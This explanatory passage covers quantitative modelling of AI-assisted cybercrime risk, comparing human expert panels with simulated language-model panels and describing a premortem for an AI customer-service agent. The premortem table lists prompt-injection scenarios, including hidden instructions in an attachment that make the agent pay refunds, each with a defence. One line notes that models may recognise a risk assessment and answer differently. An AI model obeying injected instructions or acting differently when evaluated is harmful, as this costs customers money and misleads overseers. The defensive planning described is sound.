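Noetel's panellists judged each risk as a whole. If a panellist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks, readers can't tell whether they expected more criminals, more skilful ones or costlier damage. A risk model separates these possibilities by breaking the threat into steps and quantities that a panel can estimate separately. Cybercrime is a good place to start, because criminals already use AI and police forces and security companies publish figures on attacks that don't involve AI.

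### The parts of the model

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risks, calculates the risk from a type of attack as the number of attacks a year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the damage each success does. Murray and colleagues split the number of attacks into attackers and attempts per attacker, and the probability of success into the steps that an attacker has to complete. With three steps, the formula is

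expected annual damage = N × A × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D

N is the number of criminal groups, A is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. The probabilities are conditional, so p₂ is the chance that an attacker who has completed the first step completes the second, and p₃ is the chance that an attacker who has completed the first two steps completes the third.

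Suppose ten groups each make 12 attempts a year to extort money from companies. They get into the company's network in 30% of attempts. Once inside, they manage to run malicious software 25% of the time, and when they do, they achieve their aim 40% of the time. Each success costs the victim $5 million.

10 × 12 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 × $5 million = $18 million a year

About 3% of the 120 attempts succeed, or 3.6 a year on average. If an AI model helps the groups write their software and raises the middle probability to 0.35, expected damage rises to $25.2 million a year, an uplift of $7.2 million, or 40%.

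The total would also be $25.2 million if AI left the attackers' skill unchanged but led four more groups to start attacking. The breakdown is useful because the two cases call for different defences. In the first case, companies need to get better at detecting malicious software, while in the second they need to cope with more attempts of the usual quality.

The example also shows that ten percentage points matter more at a step where attackers usually fail. Raising the last probability from 0.40 to 0.50 would increase the damage by only 25%. SaferAI looks for such bottlenecks by calculating how much each step contributes to the improbability of the whole attack:

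share of step i = ln pᵢ / (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃)

The shares in the example are 34%, 40% and 26%, so the middle step is the main obstacle. With AI they become 38%, 33% and 29%, and the first step, getting into the network, is now the main obstacle.

### Why the probabilities have to be conditional

Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and complete any step half the time, while the rest complete any step one time in ten. On average, groups complete each step 30% of the time. But five out of six attempts that get past the first step come from skilled groups, so the chance of completing the second step, given the first, is 43%. The chance of completing the third, given the first two, is 48%. The true chance of completing all three is 6.3%. Panellists who overlooked that each step depends on completing the earlier ones, and answered 30% each time, would produce an estimate of 2.7%.

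Analysts usually begin by using crime statistics and past cases to set baseline values for a world in which criminals make no significant use of AI. The panel then estimates how each value would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability, which the organisers describe by a benchmark score. When a developer releases a new model, anyone can use its score to look up the panel's estimate without reconvening the panel. This works only if the benchmark is a good guide to what criminals could do with the model.

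### A pilot on a single step

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on one step, the development and deployment of malicious software against a large company. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five tasks with times between seven minutes and five and a half hours, and asked panellists how likely the criminals would be to succeed if each task were the hardest their AI model could solve. They told panellists to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded and that the criminals had got round any restrictions on the model. They also gave them a baseline of a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

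The organisers invited 20 experts, and eleven accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left halfway through the two-hour online workshop, so seven gave complete answers. The organisers then excluded two people who had misread the question.

The remaining experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated a 40% to 65% chance with a model that solved the whole benchmark. Strictly speaking, no expert had considered such a model, because four of the benchmark's tasks had taken humans longer than the hardest one the experts saw.

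The range is wide because two groups, which discussed the tasks separately, gave different estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports an average gap of 16.6 percentage points between them. In the published estimates, the gap was small for the easiest task and about twice the average for the hardest. The table gives each group's mean estimate after discussion.

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Gap |
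|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 point |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 points |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 points |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition tasks are tidy puzzles, whereas a real attack involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Using these last estimates as the middle probability in the invented example gives annual damage of $52 million with Group A's figure and $27 million with Group B's.

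Only five people answered the question about the hardest task, three in Group A and two in Group B. Their mean answer was 58%, but nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%. The answers were also not independent, since one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The result therefore reflects two lines of argument more than five separate judgements. With so few people, we can't tell whether dividing them into different groups would have produced the same split.

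Some of the disagreement arose because the question left out details. Experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or had managed it once. Human solving time was an imperfect measure of difficulty. Group A's estimate dropped from the second task to the third, although the third had taken humans almost three times as long. One member explained that the third task was more tedious than creative. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Organisers could check for this by giving different panellists the tasks in different orders.

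### A panel for a whole attack

Later that year SaferAI extended the approach from one step to nine complete attack scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; cited in other papers as Barrett and colleagues) used a human panel for only one scenario, in which a small professional gang locks up a smaller company's data and demands a ransom. For the other eight, it used simulated experts based on language models.

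The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. Each expert had to estimate ten factors in the scenario at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate took four answers under the IDEA protocol, so every expert had to give 200 numbers, along with written reasons. The experts did this twice, and superforecasters led the discussion in between. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating the scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

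The researchers limited the work by leaving out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. This is sensible because AI could raise an 85% chance to 100% at most, which would increase expected damage by less than 18%, whereas it could double or triple a probability that starts at 25%.

The study used Cybench for some factors and a second benchmark, BountyBench, for others. BountyBench tests whether models can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts' estimates rose more steeply between the easiest and hardest tasks on BountyBench than on Cybench. The experts may have considered real flaws a better guide to real attacks, but the five BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty.

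Scores on Cybench were rising quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60% that autumn. Developers have released much more capable models since. The pilot's estimate of 30 to 35% was for the models of early 2025, so its estimate for a model that solves the whole benchmark is probably more relevant now.

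Some experts gave odd estimates even though they had weeks to answer. One gave a value only a third of the baseline, although AI was supposed to be helping the attackers, and may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same value for all five levels of ability, perhaps believing that AI makes no further difference to that factor. The organisers need the experts' written reasons to know whether these explanations are right.

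One question also did not make clear whether it asked for the average payment from victims who pay or the average across all victims of a successful attack. According to its briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000, so the average across all victims is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with simulated panels, most of the panellists started from the lower figure. If a risk model already includes the chance that a victim pays as a separate factor, using the lower figure counts that chance twice and understates the damage by 70%.

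### From ranges to a distribution of damage

After the experts answer, the analysts have to combine ten uncertain factors into one estimate. Murray and colleagues first turned each expert's range for a probability into a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the expert considers each value between 0 and 1. The curve can be skewed in either direction, and it excludes impossible probabilities such as 110%.

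For quantities such as damage, they used a version of the same curve, called PERT, with a lowest value a, a highest value b and a most likely value m. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the curve for damage runs from $1 million to $11 million and peaks at $3 million, the mean is (1 + 12 + 11) / 6 = $4 million. An analyst who used the expert's best guess of $3 million would understate the average loss, because losses could extend much further above that guess than below it.

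The researchers then used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and combines the values into a figure for annual damage. The figures from all the runs form a distribution. If 10% of them exceed $50 million, the model gives a 10% chance that expected annual damage is above $50 million.

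Each run uses a single expert's answers because someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others. This affects the result. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 20% chance of success and another gives each 40%. Averaging their answers step by step gives 30% for each step and 0.3³ = 2.7% for the whole attack. Keeping each expert's answers together gives 0.8% and 6.4% for the whole attack, which average 3.6%.

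The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a 25% chance can at most quadruple, while the number of criminal groups could rise from ten to 15 or 500.

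The panel disagreed most about the factors for which benchmarks provide the least evidence, which is awkward for a method that relies on them. A hacking test provides some evidence of whether a model can help with a technical step, but almost none of how many people will take up crime because the work has become easier.

The human panel's combined distribution was so skewed that the mean increase in damage lay above the middle half of the results. A minority of very high values pulled up the mean, and the increase was smaller than the mean in more than three quarters of the runs. A reader who sees only the mean could easily mistake it for the typical outcome.

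The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people who know they are in a minority perhaps should. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It measures how experts respond to disagreement rather than how accurate they are, since a lone dissenter with a narrow range may be right. But the variation between experts is a reason not to treat one panellist's "80% confident" as equivalent to another's.

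Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and consider the comparisons between factors more useful. For example, attackers take two steps to extend their control inside a network, and SaferAI found that the greater obstacle without AI became the lesser one with the AI of late 2025. A company deciding where to add defences could use this even if the total in dollars were badly wrong, although the finding still rests on nine people's judgement.

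### How errors multiply

Because the model multiplies its factors together, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the total. The invented example has six factors. If every estimate is 20% too high, as when a careful panellist says 0.30 and the true value is 0.25, the total is 1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99 times the correct figure, and the model gives $54 million instead of $18 million. If every estimate is 20% too low, it gives $4.7 million.

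If the panel's errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel out. Six unrelated errors of about 20% typically make the final estimate wrong by a factor of 1.2^√6, or about 1.6. The final uncertainty therefore depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause. With AI they often will, because a panel that underestimates how good next year's models will be is likely to underestimate their help at every step.

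Breaking the estimate into more steps gives the experts narrower questions, which may reduce the error in each answer, but it also adds factors to multiply, so it doesn't necessarily help. An analyst can find the factors that matter most by varying them one at a time over the range that the experts consider plausible. In the example, varying the damage (D) between $4 million and $6 million moves the total between $14.4 million and $21.6 million, while varying the number of groups (N) between 5 and 50 moves it between $9 million and $90 million. Further work on the number of groups would therefore be far more useful than further work on the damage.

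### Scarce experts and assumed independence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these difficulties. Participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the field under threat and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare. SaferAI's experience is consistent with this, as nine of the 43 people it approached agreed to take part. Participants suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but left open whether generalists can judge how much an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack.

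The workshop paper also describes the usual assumption that the factors in a model are independent as "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Conditional questions partly address this problem, because they ask about attackers who have already got through the earlier steps. They don't account for links between, say, the number of attackers and the damage per attack, or for the chance that the same misjudgement about AI affects every answer.

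Modelling these links directly would require many more estimates. With n factors, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

Five factors make 10 pairs, and ten factors, as in SaferAI's ransom scenario, make 45. An expert who has already supplied 50 estimates would also have to judge how strongly the factors in each pair move together, which is harder than making any of the original estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra numbers could outweigh the benefit of adding them, and they see this as a reason to use models with few factors. Several participants doubted that fine detail was worthwhile when the data behind it were so poor.

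A simpler precaution is to calculate the total twice, once assuming the errors are unrelated and once assuming they all go in the same direction. In the example, 20% errors could make the total wrong by a factor of 1.6 in the first case and 3 in the second. This does not show which figure is closer to the truth, but it keeps decision-makers from seeing only the narrower range.

The workshop participants also pointed out that a model of a few scenarios covers only part of the danger. If the nine scenarios are sound but criminals invent a tenth, the total will be too low. Such totals are therefore better suited to comparing defences than to showing that a risk is below an acceptable limit. Participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of annual damage but the same defence reduces it most in all of them, a company can act on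 that result.

Nobody has yet checked SaferAI's risk models against records of actual attacks. This would be hard even with good records, because victims often don't disclose attacks and reports rarely establish what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of a risk model instead, through trials in which only some participants have an AI model. The laboratory trial with 153 novices did this for biology, and it showed that experts can be far off even about how participants without AI would perform. A similar trial could replace a panel's estimate for one step of a cyberattack with a measurement, though only for the AI models available at the time.

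### Asking for the total directly

A more basic objection is that splitting the estimate into factors may not be worth the trouble. In a comment on SaferAI's post, a reader named Fabien argued that it would be more accurate to describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage. He pointed out that the factors affect one another. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total can allow for this, whereas SaferAI's model holds defences constant. Fabien also noted that experts could agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total. The model's result would not show that disagreement, because the organisers had chosen how to combine the answers.

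Krys, who replied for SaferAI, said that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about. He cited older research in which people gave better estimates when they broke a quantity into parts. He argued that experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack, and that a single total does not show where the risk comes from. But he conceded that the gain from better answers might be lost when the model combines them, and that SaferAI had not compared the two approaches.

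The two approaches suit somewhat different purposes. A company deciding which defence to buy needs the breakdown, because a total of $18 million does not show which step to make harder. A regulator who wants to know whether total losses will pass some limit has more reason to ask for the total, because the reactions the model leaves out could easily affect losses more than the steps it includes.

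Krys said that SaferAI would like to check experts' direct estimates of the total against the total calculated from their separate estimates, but lacked the time and the money to pay experts. The comparison need not cost much if the same panel gives both. The organisers could ask for the total before panellists see the breakdown, then show them the figure that their separate answers imply. If a panellist says $60 million and the model gives $18 million, either the model omits something the panellist has in mind, such as new groups joining in, or the panellist has not thought through what the separate estimates imply. The organisers could use one more question to ask the panellist which it is.

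## Using language models as panel members

SaferAI's human panel took eight weeks and $10,000 to estimate one cybercrime scenario out of nine. A three-round Delphi typically lasts three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a 1990 assessment of five US nuclear power plants. A panel's estimates can also be out of date within a week if a developer releases a much better AI model, and there is rarely money to bring the experts back.

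Some researchers have tried replacing the human experts on a panel with language models. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's exercise this way, each run took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with one model and $76 with another.

### How a simulated panel works

An early example, *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), used one small model, GPT-4o mini, as both the facilitator and the whole panel. The simulated experts answered questions about the future of generative AI over five rounds. They differed only in their backgrounds, such as nationality, education and experience, which a program chose at random. The researchers ran the study three times to see whether the results were similar, but similar results would not show that the forecasts were accurate, because the model could repeat the same mistake in each run.

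Lorenz and Fritz call their version Scalable Delphi. The organisers write a question Q and assemble the evidence E. They then give a language model five personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts. For the cybersecurity questions, these were a defensive security specialist, an analyst of malicious software, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The estimate of panellist j in round r is

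qⱼ,ᵣ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, Fᵣ₋₁)

where M is the language model, πⱼ is the persona, and Fᵣ₋₁ is the feedback from the previous round, which is empty in the first. M, Q and E are the same for the whole panel, so only the persona and the randomness in the model's output can make the first answers differ.

Each simulated panellist returns an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The model also acts as mediator, summarising the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to anyone. The panellists then answer again, and the organisers usually take the mean or median of the final answers.

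### Predicting scores that are already known

To check the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz needed questions with known answers. They used three benchmarks that measure how many cybersecurity tasks AI agents (language models equipped with tools) can complete. Two of them, Cybench and BountyBench, were the ones SaferAI had used. The third, CyberGym, tests whether agents can demonstrate flaws in open-source software. The researchers hid one score, showed the simulated panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score.

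The two leading commercial models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gave estimates that correlated closely with the measured scores (0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other scores. Their errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they had to state the scores without seeing any others, so they were not just reciting published results.

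The researchers then withheld the agents' names and the descriptions, leaving only the numbers. The table shows how well the estimates distinguished between agents on the same type of task.

| Benchmark | Correlation, names and descriptions withheld | Correlation, full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

On Cybench and CyberGym, the signal disappeared when the panel couldn't see the agents' names. The negative figures are probably the result of guessing. If a panel guesses near the average of the visible scores, hiding a high score lowers that average, so the guesses for the best agents come out slightly too low. On BountyBench, some signal remained because the panel could see how each unnamed agent had done on other types of task.

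Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, which suggests that the models were using what they knew about how capable each agent was. In one example, the model placed GPT-4o at about 30% because it was weaker than an agent that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. That is sensible, but estimating how many ransom gangs there will be in 2028 is much harder, because there are no known figures to place the estimate between. On CyberGym, the error was largest when the hidden agent had outperformed all the visible ones. Most forecasts of AI threats are of this kind, since they concern systems more capable than any so far.

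The test also used a single round with no mediator, so it provides no evidence that the feedback helps. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on known scores as necessary for a model to serve on a panel, but a model that passes the test may still be bad at estimating things that nobody can observe.

### Repeating three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. They began with SaferAI's pilot on malicious software, where Group A's and Group B's estimates had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Group A's estimates differed from GPT-5.1's by only 5 points and from Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

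GPT-5.1's 5-point difference from Group A is less reassuring than it seems, because it means the model was at least 11.6 points from Group B, and nobody knows which group was right. Both models also gave much higher estimates than the humans (51% to 61%, compared with 30% to 39%) for the task that one human expert had called more tedious than creative.

In the ransom scenario, the simulated panels' medians were close to the human medians for probabilities, but not always for open-ended counts. The table shows the final medians for the case where the criminals' AI could solve the hardest task.

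| | Without AI | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,000 attacks a year with GPT-5.1's figures and 158,000 with Claude Opus 4.1's. Both panels listed much the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons don't explain the gap.

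The third study was a 2019 elicitation in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by dates up to 2300. Lorenz and Fritz found that the simulated panels were closest to the human medians for near dates and diverged from them for later ones. Even for 2050, both models' medians under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

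This study also shows how easily organisers can update a simulated panel. The researchers added a few years of newer measurements, which were close to the earlier trend, and ran the GPT-5.1 panel again. Its medians, including those for 2300, fell by 11% to 28%. The researchers don't claim that so little new data justifies such a large change.

### The ransom question

The question about the average ransom was ambiguous, and both simulated panels gave much lower figures than the human experts. The humans started from the $550,000 average for victims who pay, while four of the five simulated panellists on each model started from the $165,000 average over all victims.

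Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer. GPT-5.1's written reasons also mentioned the lower starting figure, but Claude Opus 4.1's did not. An organiser who read only the written reasons would have seen phrases such as "modest increases" and might have concluded that the panel thought AI would make little difference.

The feedback then made matters worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 panellist had used the intended figure and estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. That panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was "an outlier on the high side". In human panels, accuracy is supposed to improve because the better informed keep their estimates, but here the panellist with the right interpretation changed its estimate without being given any argument against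 it. The GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its estimate and pointed out that the others were probably answering a different question.

After the researchers reworded the question, every simulated panellist started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel then stayed within 6% of the human median throughout, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human figure for the most capable AI. Finding and fixing this kind of ambiguity is perhaps the best use of a simulated panel at present, because it doesn't require trusting the panel's estimates.

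### Why SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower totals

Murray and colleagues had already used simulated experts for SaferAI's other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and asked for a single round of estimates, because a second round brought no clear improvement in early trials. To check the method, they also ran it on the scenario the human panel had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

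These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied to get the total risk. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each 70% lower than the human panel's, its total is less than 3% of the human total (0.3³ = 0.027). In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

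The models err in different directions. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the humans, GPT-5.1 was fairly close, and Claude Opus 4.1 was far higher for the most capable AI. An organiser therefore can't correct a simulated panel by multiplying its answers by a fixed number.

The simulated experts' ranges caused a less obvious problem. In two of the nine scenarios, the models implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. Their written reasons partly explain this, since the models claimed that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, if the baseline for damage runs from $1 million to $11 million with a most likely value of $3 million, the mean is $4 million under SaferAI's formula. If a simulated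 expert keeps the $3 million but gives a range of $2 million to $4 million, the mean is $3 million. Expected damage falls by a quarter, even though nothing in the expert's answer suggests that AI makes attacks less harmful.

### False agreement

A simulated panel can agree closely because its members all run on the same model. In the ransom scenario, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Mediation cut the difference between personas to 0.5 points but left the difference between models almost unchanged, at 4.4. If a report gave only one model's final answers, the panel would look nearly unanimous, even though another model's answers would differ by several points.

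The personas seem to matter little. In the pilot study, when the researchers replaced the five professional personas with five identical superforecaster personas, the average estimates changed by only two or three points.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such a panel is worth. If the errors of n equally accurate panellists have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

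n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent panellists. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an assumption here, five personas are worth 1.19 independent experts and a hundred are worth 1.25. Adding personas costs almost nothing, but it adds almost nothing either.

Using models from different companies helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four models from different developers predicted all 104 matches. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of them, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Some of this agreement is harmless, since independent experts would also usually pick the favourite. But the models had all searched the web for evidence, and forecasters who use the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

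Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread. Organisers should also avoid treating the simulated panellists' ranges as confidence intervals, because the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases in the benchmark tests.

### How well models forecast

Models have become much better at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of real-world questions. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old predictions as the baseline.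 Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but this does not help it forecast a threat that has no market.

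A direct contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so a larger panel of models can easily perform worse.

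Risk models, however, rely on conditional questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that language models had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Risk models also need estimates of what AI causes. Gangs with better AI may succeed more often partly because they are richer and more skilled to begin with, and a forecast of their success rate would not separate the effect of AI from the effects of money and skill. To measure whether language models can distinguish such effects, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

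Language models are also weak at forecasting progress in AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which it then did. A simulated panel may therefore underestimate AI, as humans tend to.

### Panels that mix people and models

Jackson and colleagues point out a circularity in asking language models how dangerous language models are. The estimates depend on the models' training data, and more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer differently. Policymakers may also distrust a figure that no human expert has endorsed, even if it is accurate. The workshop paper recommends developing methods that combine models' estimates with human oversight.

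SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. This catches absurd answers, but a reviewer may anchor on a reasonable-looking number. Another approach, AutoElicit, lets experts describe what they know in ordinary language, which a model then turns into a probability distribution. Jackson and colleagues consider it promising but note that its developers tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, where the quantities are less ambiguous than in AI risk. Lorenz and Fritz also cite a 2024 study of hybrid panels by Mueller and colleagues, in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but tended to be more positive.

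An organiser who wants to try a mixed panel could give the draft questions to two or three models, check the traces for misunderstandings, and fix the wording. The human experts would then give their first estimates before seeing any from the models. If time is short, the experts could concentrate on the questions where the models disagree, plus a random sample of the others, since the models may all agree on a wrong answer.

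Each model should count as one panellist, however many personas it plays. For example, five people might put the chance of a leak from a company's email system at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, a mean of 19.4%. If the organisers add five personas of one model, each with an estimate of 5%, the mean falls to 12.2%, and a company that postpones launches when the mean is above 15% would go ahead. Counting the model once gives a mean of 17%, so the company would postpone.

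## Running an exercise inside an organisation

A company's own staff know whether its night shift can switch off its AI system, information that outside experts and language models don't have. The table shows what the main forms of internal exercise produce and what each is used for.

| Exercise | What it produces | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | A ranked list of reasons why a plan might fail | Finds threats |
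| Scenario workshop | A few stories about the future and the dangers in each | Finds threats |
| Fishbone diagram or causal map | A diagram of what could cause a danger | Finds the causes of threats |
| Tabletop exercise | A list of gaps in the organisation's emergency plans | Tests the response |
| Anonymous staff survey | Worries, and how many people share them | Finds threats |
| Internal prediction market | A probability that changes with the news | Estimates likelihood |

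### A premortem, step by step

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem and popularised it in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Staff at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina tried it soon afterwards. In 2017 the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run such sites for the US Department of Energy, recommended the technique. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* gives detailed instructions.

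Suppose the company whose AI system answers customers' email now wants an AI agent that can open customers' accounts, change their contact details, reset passwords and pay refunds. It plans to launch the agent on 1 March 2027 and holds a premortem in early January, when the plan is detailed enough to criticise but people are not yet so committed to it that they take criticism personally.

Eight people attend: the project manager, an engineer, a security specialist, a customer service manager, a lawyer, an accountant, someone from the night shift, and a "wild card", EFCOG's term for an experienced person from outside the project. The project manager explains the plan. The facilitator then reads out the prompt:

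> It is 1 December 2027. We switched the agent off last month after customers lost money, and the regulator is investigating us. The project was a total failure. Write down everything that caused it.

Participants have to treat the failure as a fact, because asking "What might go wrong?" invites them to reply that not much will. EFCOG's facilitators ask the team to imagine a failure so bad that colleagues avoid looking at one another in the street.

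Everyone then writes in silence for up to 20 minutes, so the most talkative person can't set the topic. EFCOG's rule of thumb is to move on when fewer than a fifth of the group are writing.

To pool the results, people take turns reading out one reason each until they have read out everything on their lists. If the first speaker read out a whole list, the others might have little left to add. The facilitator writes every reason on the wall and merges two only if the people who wrote them agree that they mean the same thing.

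To rank the reasons, each person puts one sticker on each of the three that worry them most. The group then works out remedies and assigns each one to a person, rather than a department, with a date before the launch. For each failure, the group also chooses an early-warning sign that the company can measure before much harm is done. The result might look like this.

| Cause of failure | Stickers | Owner, remedy and date | Early-warning sign |
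|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster persuades the agent to change a customer's email address, then requests a new password | 7 | Security specialist: require a code sent to the old address, by 15 January | Four or more accounts in a week with both changes within 24 hours |
| Hidden instructions in an attachment make the agent pay refunds | 6 | Engineer: block refunds over $50 without human approval, by 22 January | Refunds in one day at twice the usual level |
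| Staff approve the agent's requests without reading them | 5 | Customer service manager: prepare fake bad requests to mix in with real ones, by 12 February | Staff approve more than one fake in ten |
| Nobody on the night shift can switch the agent off | 4 | Night-shift member: get access for two people per shift, by 29 January | A monthly test takes over ten minutes |
| The agent applies outdated refund rules | 2 | Lawyer: set up a weekly check of the rules, by 5 February | Any refund under a withdrawn rule |

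A warning threshold should be low enough to catch trouble early but high enough that people don't learn to ignore it. If the company normally sees one account a week with both changes, chance alone will produce four or more in about 2% of weeks. A threshold of four would therefore cause roughly one false alarm a year, which staff can tolerate. A threshold of two would cause about one every four weeks.

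The stickers show how much a cause concerns people, not how probable it is, and a cause that only one or two people know about may get few votes. If both stickers for the outdated rules came from the only people who handle refunds, that cause should probably rank higher. Before the group drops a low-ranked cause, the facilitator should ask whoever wrote it what evidence they have.

Premortems most often go wrong when participants list causes, such as "poor communication", that nobody can take responsibility for or measure. The facilitator can ask whoever wrote such a cause what exactly went wrong on the day and who failed to tell whom.

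### Do premortems work?

A 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may have been trivial. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces to this paper the claim that a premortem makes people 30% better at spotting risks. Advocates often make this claim, and EFCOG repeats a version of it. Klein's article described the result as an increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but the study does not support the word "correctly".

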